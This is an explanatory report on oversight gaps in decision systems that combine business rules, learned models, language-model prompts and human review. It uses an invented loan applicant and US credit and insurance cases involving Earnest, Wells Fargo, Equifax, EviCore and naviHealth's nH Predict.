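# Oversight gaps in decision systems that combine business rules, learned models and prompts

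## How a hybrid decision pipeline works

When a bank decides on a loan or an insurer on a claim, software usually does much of the deciding, and that software usually has several parts. A hybrid decision pipeline is a chain of rules, learned models, language-model components and human steps that together produce one decision. Staff write the rules by hand. A learned model is a formula whose weights a computer has fitted to past cases. A language-model component is software like ChatGPT, which reads and writes text under written instructions. People handle whatever the software passes to them.

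Most of a hybrid decision pipeline is old, and the language model is the recent addition. The US Department of Agriculture guarantees rural home loans with a system that runs a mortgage scorecard alongside a rules engine, and it tells lenders that the system does not replace the judgment of experienced underwriters. Commercial loan software works in a similar way. Oracle's *Underwriting*, a chapter of a product manual, describes how an application goes through prescreening checks, receives a credit bureau report and a score, and is then placed in a queue based on the score.

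A hybrid decision pipeline has six layers: input data, rules, the learned model, cut-offs, prompts and scaffold, and human review. One loan application can pass through all six.

### One application, from form to letter

In this invented example, Carol Dietz applies to her bank for an unsecured four-year loan of $12,000. On the form, she reports monthly income of $3,400 from a clinic job and $1,200 from evening bookkeeping, and rent of $1,150.

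**Data retrieval.** The bank's software takes the form and fetches a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's borrowing records. The report lists a $6,000 card balance and an $18,000 student loan on which payments have not yet begun, but it gives no monthly payment for either. Most banks fill such gaps with a business rule, for example by assuming a payment of 1.5 to 2.5 percent of the balance, according to *Retail Lending*, a booklet for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. Dietz's bank assumes 2 percent, or $480 a month for the two debts. With her rent and $328 for the new loan, her monthly obligations come to $1,958, which is 42.6 percent of her income. The step produces a row of such figures. A data engineering team usually owns the step, with the bureau as an outside supplier, and the step changes when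 either of them alters a field or a conversion.

A **knockout rule** is a hand-written condition that declines a case automatically, whatever its score. Dietz's bank has four, which decline minors, people in bankruptcy, people whose debt the bank has written off in the past 24 months, and anyone whose obligations exceed 45 percent of income. The rules take the row of figures as input and return "decline" or "continue". Dietz passes narrowly. If the bank had assumed payments of 2.5 percent, which is still within the OCC's range, her obligations would have been $2,078, or 45.2 percent of her income, and the bank would have declined her before any model scored her.

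Credit policy or compliance staff usually own these rules and change them by editing a table. *AI Assisted Workflow Optimization and Automation* (2026) describes a careful version of this process. Legal constraints take precedence over internal policies, and both take precedence over the model's score, so a hard regulatory match overrides the model. Each new rule must pass unit tests, a trial run on historical cases and a gradual release.

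**The learned score.** Next the software feeds Dietz's figures and payment history to a model that estimates how likely she is to default. A common form is logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

Each x is a fact about the applicant, such as the months since her last missed payment. Each w is a weight, and the fitting procedure picks the weights that make the estimates best match which past borrowers repaid. For Dietz, p is 6.5 percent over two years. If the model is well calibrated, about 65 in 1,000 borrowers with that estimate will default. Data scientists own the model and change it by retraining it on newer loans, which is slow and normally leads to new checks.

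A model's probability still has to be turned into a decision. *CredWise* (2026), which presents a research prototype for credit decisions, says that the probability of default alone may not be enough to lend on. The score and the rules can also disagree. In its *Selling Guide*, Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from US lenders, uses the category "Approve/Ineligible" for loans that satisfy its credit risk assessment but fail its eligibility criteria.

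The **cut-off** is the score at which a case is approved, declined or sent for review. People choose it, and they can use simple arithmetic to do so. Let p be the probability that a borrower defaults, G the bank's gain on a loan that is repaid and L its loss on one that defaults. Lending is profitable on average when (1 − p)G is greater than pL, or when p is below G/(G + L). With a gain of $900 and a loss of $8,100, the break-even point is 10 percent. Dietz's bank declines above 10 percent, approves below 5 and reviews the cases between, so her 6.5 percent goes to review. If the bank's own borrowing costs rise and the gain shrinks to $500, the break-even point drops to 5.8 percent. If the bank then lowers its decline cut-off to 5.8 percent, it declines Dietz even though the model and her score haven't changed.

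Lending or risk managers own the cut-off, and they can sometimes change it by editing one number. *AI Assisted Workflow Optimization and Automation* describes a design in which operations staff respond to a rise in false alarms by adjusting two thresholds and leaving the legal rules unchanged. OCC guidance from 1997, since rescinded, listed active management of cut-offs as one remedy for a scoring model whose performance had declined.

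Rules and cut-offs together sort applications into four groups: automatic approval, automatic decline, recommended approval and recommended decline. Most unsecured loan applications are approved or declined automatically, according to the OCC's *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management*, the examiners' more recent handbook. Because banks prefer to automate as much as they can, the handbook calls the criteria at each decision point "extremely important". It says the appropriate level of management should approve the criteria and there should be a clear audit trail.

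**The language model.** Dietz's case is in the review band, so the bank wants proof of the bookkeeping income. She uploads fourteen monthly bank statements and a tax return. A language model reads them under a system prompt, the written instructions it receives before each case. The prompt tells it to find deposits from self-employment, average them over twelve months, flag any client who supplies more than half, and fill in a fixed set of fields, ending with a recommendation. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the code around the model that controls what it sees, which tools it can use and how its actions are checked. In this case, the scaffold turns the files into text, picks the pages and rejects any answer with an empty field. The model's output confirms $1,200 a month, flags one client who pays 80 percent of it, and recommends approval. A product or engineering team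 typically owns both the prompt and the scaffold, sometimes with a vendor, and anyone with access can rewrite the prompt in plain English in minutes.

**Human review.** A reviewer receives the file with its recommendation and declines the loan because most of the bookkeeping income depends on one client, and without that income Dietz's obligations would take 57.6 percent of her wages. This is an override, in which a person or rule replaces the outcome another component recommended. Lenders call it a high-side override when they refuse someone whose score would pass, and a low-side override when they accept someone whose score would fail. Neither is improper in itself, but the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003) warns that frequent overrides suggest a mismatch between the scoring system and the lender's policy, and that inconsistent ones can amount to unlawful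 discrimination. The head of credit operations usually owns this layer, which changes through guidelines, training, staffing and limits on what each officer may approve alone.

**The notice.** A US lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice, in which it gives its specific reasons. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and from Regulation B, which implements the Act. Once the application is complete, the lender has 30 days. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, ties the reasons to the part of the process that the applicant failed:

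- If a factor triggered an automatic denial, the lender must disclose that factor.
- If the score sank the application, the reasons must relate to factors the system actually scored.
- If the score fell into a gray band and a person then refused, the reasons must come from both.

Dietz is in the gray band, so her letter has to cover scored factors, perhaps her card balance, as well as the reviewer's doubt about her income. Compliance staff own the letter's template and its list of reasons. To fill in the template correctly, they need a decision log, which records what each component received and produced for one case. This record is harder to assemble when the rules engine and the model write to separate logs.

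### Rules, estimates and instructions

Three kinds of logic produced Dietz's result, and they go wrong in different ways.

A written rule gives the same answer each time. An applicant at 44.9 percent passes the bank's ceiling and one at 45.1 percent fails, today and next month, and anyone who can read the table can see why. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) treats rules as the easiest kind of automated decision to reconstruct because the rule set and the inputs are enough. Mistakes are equally consistent, since a wrong rule is wrong for every case it applies to.

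A learned model also gives the same result for the same inputs, here 6.5 percent, until someone retrains it. But that number is an estimate from past cases. Such estimates can be accurate across ten thousand borrowers and still be little help in predicting whether Dietz will repay. In a logistic regression, analysts can calculate exactly how much each fact added to the sum used to compute p by multiplying the fact's value by its weight. With more complex models, they often have to approximate each fact's contribution. The bank can check how accurate the estimates were only months or years later, once it knows how enough of the loans turned out.

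A prompt is an instruction in ordinary language, which a language model usually but not always follows. A model told to average twelve months of deposits may instead average all fourteen months in its input, and it may do so for one applicant but not the next. Many systems choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt and file can produce different answers. Solozobov, writing about systems in which several language-model agents share a task, notes that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning routinely changes the output. A line such as "never count transfers from the applicant's own savings as income" therefore looks like a rule in a policy table, but it isn't guaranteed to be applied. A bank that needs that guarantee has to build the rule into the scaffold, for instance as code that removes such transfers before the model reads the statement.

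In the hybrid systems that Solozobov describes, data scientists are responsible for the model's performance and business or compliance staff for the rules, and both groups may lack a full understanding of how the two interact. In his example, a pipeline reviews only payments with a fraud score of 0.75 or higher. A payment that scores 0.72 goes through and turns out to be fraudulent. The model may have scored it too low, or the threshold may have been wrong for payments of that type, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

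### Failures outside the model

A failure outside the model is a harmful outcome that a change to another layer would have prevented, even with every learned model, including the language model, left unchanged. Reviewers can test for such a failure by changing only that layer, running the case again and checking whether the harm disappears.

In the first, an analyst at Dietz's bank sets the look-back period for written-off debts to 240 months instead of the 24 months in the policy. A man who defaulted on one of the bank's cards eleven years ago, and has paid everything since, applies for a loan and gets an automatic refusal. If the analyst corrects the period to 24 months and changes nothing else, the application goes on to the scoring model, which rates his risk of default at 3 percent, well inside the range for approval. The error in the rules is the only cause of the failure, since the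 knockout rule ended the case before the model ran.

The second case has causes in two layers. A taxi driver earns $5,000 a month, all of it from self-employment, and uploads blurred photographs of his bank statements. The language model cannot read them. Its system prompt requires a number for monthly income and provides no way to report a missing one, so it enters 0. A later rule then declines him because his verified income is below $1,500. The bank could prevent this wrongful refusal by changing either the prompt or the rule. It could rewrite the prompt to allow "unreadable", if its software already sends missing values to a reviewer. Or it could keep the prompt and change the rule so that a reviewer sees any file in which the income read from the documents is zero but the income on the form is not. The prompt's owner reasonably wanted tidy fields, and the rule's owner reasonably wanted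 an income floor.

A positive result does not rule out a fault in the model. The taxi driver's refusal was a failure outside the model, but a language model better at reading bad photographs would also have prevented it. The test must count only changes that the firm could reasonably keep in place for all its cases. Otherwise, every bad score would count as a failure of human review, because a reviewer could in principle reverse any single decision. Changing one part at a time can also miss a cause. If the taxi driver also had an eleven-year-old default with the bank, the mistyped rule would refuse him even after someone fixed the prompt, and his file would reach a reviewer only if both were fixed.

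### Who checks what

Several kinds of check bear on a pipeline like this one, and they begin from different objects.

Discrimination law can start from outcomes. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face leads to markedly worse outcomes for a protected group. For example, a 45 percent ceiling on obligations mentions no group but might exclude one far more often than others. The standing of disparate impact in US credit law is in dispute. A 2026 CFPB rule removed it as a ground of liability under Regulation B, and two organizations have sued over the change (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). An adverse action notice instead starts with a single applicant and gives the reasons for that applicant's refusal.

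Model validation is a firm's own check that a model is soundly built and performs as intended. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which US bank supervisors issued jointly in April 2026, describes this check and adds that even a fundamentally sound model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. In an audit, someone other than a system's builders examines the system or its decisions against a stated standard. A model evaluation, or "eval", tests a language model's abilities or behavior on a fixed set of tasks. Developers often run evals before any bank has written a prompt for the model. An end-to-end test compares what enters the whole pipeline with the final decision.

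In the example of the mistyped 240, a validator could find the scoring model excellent and an evaluator could find the language model excellent while the bank kept refusing people over debts from a decade ago. An end-to-end test would have exposed the error if the test cases had included an old default. Whether oversight catches this kind of failure depends on its scope, so the evidence on supervisors, laws, audits and model evaluations needs to show which layers each of them covers.

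## Credit failures in rules, input data and overrides

US regulators have described three credit cases, involving the student lender Earnest, the bank Wells Fargo and the credit bureau Equifax, in which most or all of the harm arose outside any learned model. All three companies settled with the regulators, so the official accounts are allegations or agency findings rather than court findings. The Wells Fargo error is the best supported because the bank itself disclosed it to investors.

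### Earnest's student loans

Earnest Operations makes and refinances student loans, and it made personal loans from 2014 to 2020. On July 10, 2025, Massachusetts announced a settlement with the company over how it decided whom to lend to and what to charge them. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, an agreement that takes the place of a lawsuit, sets out the terms. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million but admitted nothing, and it denies the allegations and any violation of state or federal law.

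Earnest put each application through up to three stages: prescreen decline, quick decline and risk score. It used models in this process and changed them over the years. The first two stages also had knockout rules, which could disqualify an applicant on a single fact. Earnest used a model's score to recommend whether to lend and at what interest rate, and until 2018 an underwriter could in practice depart from either recommendation.

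Most of the allegations against Earnest concern rules, people and paperwork, although the state presented the case as one about artificial intelligence. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) has "AI use" in its headline and mentions AI underwriting models in the line below. The settlement defines an AI model broadly, as any algorithmic program or tool that Earnest uses for automated decisions in underwriting. That definition would cover a table of points that somebody typed in.

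The plainest case is a rule that Earnest used until June 30, 2023, to automatically refuse any non-citizen without a green card, the document that proves permanent residence. The rule ran in the prescreen stage, before applicants had submitted a full application or Earnest had assessed their ability to repay. It turned away Massachusetts applicants for all three kinds of loan. The attorney general alleges that the rule created a risk of worse outcomes for applicants of some national origins and so violated the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The settlement does not include the number of people refused or an estimate of how many would have repaid.

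Validating the risk score could not have exposed this rule, because validation compares scores with what borrowers later did, and these applicants were never scored and never borrowed. To find the problem, someone had to read the list of rules, or count the refusals at each stage and check who was refused.

Another allegation concerns Earnest's first model for refinancing, a scorecard. People, not a learning algorithm, chose its variables and weights, on the hypothesis that these would predict default. Until September 13, 2017, the scorecard included the Cohort Default Rate, the US Department of Education's average rate of loan default associated with a college. Two applicants with the same income and debts could therefore score differently because of where they had studied. A higher score also brought a better interest rate. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleges that the variable produced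 a disparate impact in both approvals and loan terms, with Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be disadvantaged by it than White applicants. The settlement does not give the size of the gap.

This scorecard is closer to a set of business rules than to a learned model, since no computer fitted its weights to past loans. It is also the one part of the Earnest case that the right check on the scoring formula could readily have caught. A validator who checked only whether the score separated good borrowers from bad might well have passed the Cohort Default Rate, because students from colleges with high default rates may default more often. A disparate impact test compares outcomes between groups. In an invented example, a lender scores 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and approves 700 from the first and 560 from the second, so the second group's approval rate is 80 percent of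 the first's. The lender then scores the same people without the college variable and approves 705 and 640, which raises the ratio to 91 percent. The difference between the two runs is the effect of that variable. According to the attorney general, Earnest never tested its models or their inputs for disparate impact.

In *No AI Law?*, a law firm's commentary on the case, Metrey (2025) interprets the allegation as an objection to the lack of a test rather than to the use of the data. That interpretation seems too narrow, because the settlement includes an allegation that Earnest violated the law each time it used the variable, and it bans the variable regardless of what a test might find.

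#### Overrides that nobody recorded

Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a credit committee to approve any exception to a model's recommendation. The attorney general alleges that until 2018, individual underwriters instead made exceptions at their own discretion, on both approval and pricing. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no written method for balancing them. For example, an underwriter could give an applicant with a job at a top law firm a lower rate than their score called for. A single manual adjustment could move an application above or below the approval threshold. In internal messages, staff discussed the biases of individual underwriters and worried that colleagues were misapplying the adjustments. Some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes.

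Earnest also had no practice for recording how underwriters made these exceptions, which matters more for oversight than the discretion itself. If a lender keeps both the model's recommendation and the final decision, an analyst can at least count how often they differ, and for whom. But without recorded reasons, the analyst can't tell whether the law-firm discount went to everyone at a law firm or only to those whose files reached a sympathetic underwriter. A validator who looked only at the score would miss the exceptions entirely, because overriding the result didn't change the score.

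The overrides may also have influenced a learned model. Earnest launched its loans for new students in 2019, and the attorney general alleges that it designed the model for them, "in part or in whole", to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. If so, the model's target included decisions that underwriters had made at their own discretion. A validator who measured how closely the model matched those decisions would have given it a better score for copying any bias they contained. This part of the case does concern the learned model, and retraining underwriters would no longer fix the problem. Someone would have to examine who made the decisions used as the target, and how.

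#### Reasons missing from the menu

The last fault was in the letters that told people why Earnest had refused them. Employees who declined an applicant by hand chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu, which programmers had fixed in the company's database. At various times the menu lacked some of the educational variables, although Earnest's models used the Cohort Default Rate, school rank and degree type. When the true reason was missing, the employee chose a different one from the menu. Earnest also deployed a model to generate reasons automatically. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, the file went to an employee, who had to work out why the underwriting model had refused the applicant but could not see how it had reached its decision.

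A letter that gives the wrong reason for a refusal can harm an applicant beyond the refusal itself, even if the score is correct. Someone whose college lowered their score might get a letter that gives a different reason, and might then spend a year fixing the wrong thing. To catch the error, a reviewer has to check the letter against the record of the decision.

Earnest had one internal check that applied across the layers. Its policy required the compliance officer to receive written certification that any new underwriting criterion complied with the company's fair lending policy. According to the attorney general, the officer never received one. Knockout rules and scorecard variables are both underwriting criteria, so following the procedure could have brought either to the same officer's attention.

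#### What Earnest must now do

The settlement sets separate duties for models, knockout rules and human judgment.

| Part of the process | Testing and control | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriting models | Fair lending tests every year, and again after trigger events such as a model update or a credible complaint from staff | For each model: algorithm, data, parameters, dates in use and test results. For each application: inputs, prediction, how Earnest used the prediction, outcome and price |
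| Knockout rules | Fair lending tests every year, and again after trigger events | For each rule: the features it considers, its thresholds, dates in use and test results. A named steward is responsible |
| Human judgment | Training, a yearly assessment of decisions and policies, and controls on overrides | Documentation of every decision, kept for at least four years |

Earnest must have a way to validate each reason in every notice it sends. It may no longer use the Cohort Default Rate or school rank as model inputs, and it must drop the green-card rule if the rule is still in use. It must also make sure that no underwriting model replicates that rule. A model trained on years of past refusals could otherwise learn to refuse the same people after the rule is deleted. Earnest has 180 days to review its own compliance. It must report to the state after fixing any problems it finds, then again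 each year for three years.

Metrey takes the case to mean that legal duties attach to every automated stage that influences who advances, as well as to the final decision. The table supports that reading, but the duties in it also cover people. The settlement does not expressly require a test of all the parts together, but the records it requires for each application would make such a test much easier to run.

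### Wells Fargo's mortgage-modification tool

When borrowers fall behind on a mortgage, the bank may offer a loan modification, which changes the terms so that they can keep the home. Wells Fargo used a software tool to determine who qualified under the rules of several programs, including those of Fannie Mae, the Federal Housing Administration and the US Treasury. The tool overstated one figure in the calculation, the attorneys' fees for a foreclosure already under way. The error affected only the calculation, and the bank never charged customers the incorrect fees, according to Wells Fargo's *Form 10-Q* (2018), its quarterly report to investors for the period ending that September.

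Suppose, as a simplified hypothetical, that a program helps borrowers whose missed payments and legal fees total no more than $20,000. A borrower has missed $18,500 in payments, and the program allows $1,200 in fees, so her total is $19,700 and she qualifies. If the tool enters $2,400 in fees by mistake, the total becomes $20,900 and the bank refuses her. The refusal results from the wrong fee figure and doesn't involve any estimate of her future behavior.

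The known damage grew each time Wells Fargo or a regulator described it. In August 2018 the bank reported that it had failed to grant modifications to about 625 qualified customers and had foreclosed on about 400 of them. It set aside $8 million to compensate customers, as Fortune (2018) reported. Three months later, after a wider internal review, the bank raised the figures to about 870 customers whom it had wrongly refused or not offered help, and about 545 foreclosures. The first error affected accounts in foreclosure between April 2010 and October 2015. The review also found related errors in the maximum fees that the programs allowed, which lasted from March 2010 until the bank introduced new controls on April 30, 2018.

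The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), which covers many other failures at the bank, gives a still higher count of about 3,200 mortgage accounts with incorrect outcomes, including wrongful foreclosures, and reports about $77.2 million in compensation. The bureau's category may be wider than the bank's, so the 3,200 does not necessarily correct the 870. Wells Fargo consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings, apart from the facts that gave the bureau jurisdiction.

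According to the CFPB, the bank learned of the overstated fees in late 2013, reviewed the matter and concluded that borrowers' chances of a modification had not suffered. It tried to correct the calculation anyway. In March 2018 it determined that the correction had not worked and that it was still failing to offer some borrowers modifications. According to a note by the law firm WBK, too, the bank detected the error twice before fully fixing it in 2018.

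Borrowers who sued went further, alleging in the *Wells Fargo Mortgage Modification Lawsuit Amended Complaint* that the bank had failed to test the tool adequately for at least eight years and had concealed one of its discoveries from regulators. The case ended in settlements totaling $40.3 million by January 2022, according to Shaak's *Class Action Lawsuit Argues Wells Fargo Needs to Do More for Consumers*.

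After finding the wrong fee, the bank reviewed in 2013 whether it had changed any decisions, and reached the wrong answer. The CFPB does not explain how. The direct way to check is to rerun the tool on the refused applications with the correct fee and count how many refusals become offers. Rerunning them after the repair would also have shown whether the repair had worked.

Neither the bank's report nor the order describes a learned score in this decision, so Wells Fargo could have validated every credit score it owned without finding the fault. Treating the tool itself as a model would have helped only if the validator had calculated the fee independently, starting from the borrower's account and the program's fee limits. A validator who entered correct fees into the eligibility test would have seen correct answers and missed the fault.

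The same order also covers a smaller data failure. From July 2013 to September 2018, Wells Fargo wrongly identified about 190 borrowers as deceased and therefore never assessed whether they qualified for a type of modification that needs no application. It is paying them about $2.4 million. A better eligibility formula would not have helped these borrowers, because the bank never applied one to them.

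It also describes a case involving a detection system for the bank's deposit accounts. Wells Fargo's automated system flagged accounts with suspicious deposits, and employees reviewed them. From at least 2011 to October 2016, when the bank believed a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze all of the customer's accounts. Affected customers lost access to their money for an average of at least two weeks, and the bank is paying more than $160 million to over a million of them. It later switched, where it could, to lesser restraints, such as a hold on the suspect deposit alone. The bank could make that change without altering the detection system. A validator might have measured how often the system flagged honest customers, which matters, but the harm from each false alarm depended on what the bank did next.

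### Equifax's fixed date

Lenders often buy credit scores from a bureau, so a fault there can reach many lenders at once. On March 17, 2022, Equifax changed the code on its Online Model Server, which calculates scores. Some scoring models use figures calculated from a person's credit file and the current date. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), the server began calculating these figures from a fixed date instead, then applied scoring models such as FICO's to the wrong figures. The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" into the live system.

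Such an error can change the decision on Carol Dietz, the invented applicant, even though every weight in the logistic regression stays the same. Suppose she last missed a payment 27 months ago, and each month since then has a weight of −0.05. A server with an old fixed date might count only 12 months. The missing 15 months add 0.75 to the sum in the formula, which multiplies her odds of default by about 2.1 and raises her estimated risk from 6.5 percent to 12.8 percent. Her bank declines anyone above 10 percent, so it would now refuse her without review.

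Equifax's coding error lasted until April 8, 2022. The company's own analysis found that more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low, and the CFPB found that 139,000 had lost 25 points or more. The bureau estimates that thousands may have received worse credit terms as a result. Equifax settled without admitting or denying these findings. The CFPB's order, *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025), mostly concerns how Equifax handled consumers' disputes about their files, so the $15 million penalty is a poor measure of the coding error.

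Equifax settled separately with two states. In the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), it agreed to pay $485,000 over an estimated 51,000 residents whose scores had fallen, and expressly denied wrongdoing. It settled with New York for $725,000 over about 76,000 residents, without admitting wrongdoing, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*.

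Equifax discovered the error itself and opened an investigation on March 22, five days after the change, though the Pennsylvania Attorney General does not record what prompted it. Equifax partly fixed the error on April 6 and fully fixed it two days later. It did not notify affected lenders and insurers until that summer, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Henry Obtains $485,000 from Equifax* (2024). It offered to reimburse them if they corrected customers' interest rates or insurance premiums, and dozens did so. That arrangement depends on lenders accepting the offer, and it does little for applicants who were refused outright and so have no interest rate to correct.

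An Equifax spokesperson told National Mortgage News that the error had not changed the information in people's credit reports. This is compatible with the CFPB's findings, because the file could record the right date for a missed payment while the server miscounted the months since then. A consumer who checked the report for mistakes would have found none. In the same month, a different coding error altered 46,400 files by duplicating disputed collection accounts, which are records of debts passed to collectors. Equifax repaired the code on April 12 but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November.

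Validation of the scoring model would almost certainly have missed the fixed date. Validation on March 16 would have come before the error existed. A bank that validated the model on March 18 by running the formula on the attributes from Equifax would have got the same low score as Equifax and counted that as a pass. Comparing scores with later repayment takes months or years, but the error lasted 22 days. A lender that tracked its average score daily might have noticed a dip, but would still have had to work out whether the applicants or the calculation had changed. The reliable check after every code change is to take a few raw credit files, count the months by hand from today's date and compare the results with the live server's.

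Pennsylvania's remedies follow the same logic. Equifax must review code that could affect consumers' scores before it goes live, and put such changes through its change-control process, with review by an internal board where appropriate. It must also train the developers involved, including on how to keep test systems separate from live ones. The remedies do not require Equifax to validate any scoring model.

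## Insurance failures in review cut-offs, staff targets and guidelines

US health insurers often require doctors to get approval, called prior authorization, before a patient has an expensive scan, a procedure or a stay in a nursing home. Much as with Carol Dietz's loan application, software handles the request first, staff compare it with written criteria, and someone signs the decision. The public evidence of failures is weaker here than in the credit cases because most of it comes from reporters and plaintiffs instead of regulators. The companies dispute most of it, and none of the lawsuits over these systems has reached a verdict.

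### EviCore's dial

EviCore, a subsidiary of the insurer Cigna, reviews prior authorization requests for more than 100 insurers, and its work affects about 100 million people. ProPublica, in an investigation with the Capitol Forum, describes the algorithm at the front of this process, which some insiders call "the dial". It works in four steps:

1. A doctor's office enters data about the patient and the procedure.
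2. The algorithm gives the request a score, which is its estimated chance of approval.
3. If the score reaches a cut-off, the software approves the request at once.
4. If the score falls short, EviCore's nurses and doctors review the request against the company's medical guidelines. Only a doctor can refuse it.

According to five former employees, EviCore can change the score below which requests go to human review. It can set this cut-off at 95 percent when it wants more denials, or at 75 percent when it wants fewer. The algorithm cannot deny requests itself, so the cut-off affects denials only by changing how many requests people review.

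An invented example with 10,000 requests shows the size of the effect.

| Score | Requests | Share that reviewers refuse | Denials with a cut-off of 75% | Denials with a cut-off of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 75% | 2,000 | 30% | 600 | 600 |
| 75% to just under 95% | 3,000 | 10% | 0 (approved automatically) | 300 |
| 95% or more | 5,000 | No review | 0 | 0 |
| All | 10,000 | | 600 | 900 |

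With the higher cut-off, denials rise from 6 percent of requests to 9 percent, although the model and the scores are unchanged. The model could even be perfectly calibrated. Reviewers' decisions would match its predictions if it gave the lowest group an average approval chance of 70 percent and the middle group 90 percent. An audit of the model would pass it at either cut-off. The higher cut-off would give the auditor more data, because automatically approved requests have no reviewer's decision to compare with the score.

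Whether the extra 300 denials harmed patients depends on whether they needed the procedures, which is a medical question. Insurers point to studies in which 20 to 45 percent of some treatments were wasteful or ineffective. If these 300 procedures were too, the lower cut-off allowed care that patients didn't need. The score can't be used to answer this because it estimates what a reviewer will decide, not what the patient needs.

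EviCore has a financial reason to prefer the higher setting under some contracts. Some insurers pay it a flat rate, but under a risk contract EviCore is responsible for paying the claims and keeps the savings or splits them with the insurer. Suppose a review costs $35. It pays for itself when the chance of refusal multiplied by the price of the procedure exceeds $35. A heart catheterization costs around $3,500, so reviewing one is worthwhile at any score below 99 percent. For a nuclear stress test, which shows how well blood flows through the heart and costs about $315, the break-even score is about 89 percent. This calculation ignores the cost of whatever the patient gets instead. Like the cut-off at Dietz's bank, this one is based on prices, and the calculation does not include medical need.

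Former employees say that EviCore adjusted the algorithm when it wasn't producing enough savings to justify its contracts, sometimes without the client's knowledge. EviCore also adjusted it in the opposite direction when doctors or employers complained about refusals. One former employee said that Aetna and Cigna had asked for "high touch" plans, which send more cases to review. Aetna did not directly address this but said that it never automates medical necessity denials. Cigna did not answer questions about such plans.

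Published denial rates are poor evidence of how the review cut-off affects denials. In Arkansas, which requires companies to publish these rates, EviCore has refused almost 20 percent of requests in full or in part since 2021. ProPublica compares this with about 7 percent in 2022 for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the federal insurance mainly for people over 65. But EviCore specializes in costly procedures, and the two figures cover different patients and different years. Following one client over time would be a better comparison. In Vermont's Medicaid program, EviCore's denial rate for heart imaging ranged from 6.1 percent in one quarter to almost 15 percent in another. Changes to the cut-off could explain the difference, but so could changes in what doctors requested, and cardiology requests there fell by 38 percent in little more than a year. An auditor would need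 the dates and sizes of any changes to the cut-off to distinguish between these explanations.

In a statement on EviCore's behalf, Cigna said the company uses algorithms only to speed up the approval of appropriate care, and that the teams that develop them work separately from reviewers. Both points are compatible with the former employees' account. Even when an algorithm can only approve requests, EviCore can increase denials by having it approve fewer of them. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that raising or lowering the number of manual reviews did not appear to violate any standard. He was more troubled by payment that depends on reducing claims.

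### The guidelines behind the reviewer

A request that reaches a human reviewer is subject to further rules, including guidelines. In 2018, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, audited Health Care Service Corporation, an insurer that used EviCore. CMS found that EviCore had played a role in "inappropriate denials" for 30 patients because it had not kept its cancer guidelines up to date. This is the firmest evidence against EviCore because it is a federal agency's finding about identified patients, although the number of patients is small. EviCore says that it routinely updates its guidelines and consults medical studies and professional societies.

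An outdated guideline can also make a learned model look accurate, much as Earnest's model could have scored well by copying its underwriters' biases. Suppose EviCore fitted its score to reviewers' past decisions, and the guideline required those reviewers to refuse a newer cancer drug. The model would give requests for the drug a low score, and an auditor would count each refusal as a correct prediction. A cancer specialist would have to read the guideline to find the fault.

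Specialists don't always agree about which care is appropriate, however. EviCore twice refused a heart catheterization for Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old Ohio man whose heart was having trouble pumping blood. It later approved a stress test, and he died of cardiac arrest about 36 hours after taking it. ProPublica asked four cardiology experts about the case. Three considered the catheterization appropriate, and the fourth would have chosen the stress test. An auditor counting wrongful denials therefore has to choose a standard of care, and can't use the company's own guidelines if the audit is testing them.

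Reviewers also need time to notice when a guideline does not fit a case. Gail Miller, a specialist in high-risk pregnancy who worked for EviCore in 2018, said that her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour and that many of the requests were outside her field.

### nH Predict and the 1 percent target

NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage plans, including UnitedHealthcare's. Its tool, nH Predict, uses facts such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar people in a database of 6 million patients, then estimates the patient's needs, length of stay and discharge date. The health news site STAT described the tool in March 2023, in a story reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

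nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days in a nursing home. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on day 17. She could not dress herself or use the bathroom without help, according to her medical notes that month. A federal judge later called the insurer's conclusion "at best, speculative" and found that the company owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

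A forecast becomes a target when staff have to match it. In 2022, naviHealth told case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3 percent of the predicted days, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to 1 percent, according to internal documents that STAT obtained and the AI Incident Database describes. For a forecast of 16.6 days, the permitted difference fell from about 12 hours to about 4.

STAT's Online Journalism Awards entry for *Denied by AI* describes this as an overall target, so it may have applied to many patients together. That would leave a little room for exceptions. In a hypothetical example, a case manager has 20 patients, each forecast to stay 15 days, for a total of 300 days. Nineteen leave on schedule and one needs ten extra days, which brings the total to 310. The case manager would have to cut one day to meet a 3 percent target (309 days) or seven to meet a 1 percent target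 (303 days), from that patient's stay or from the others'.

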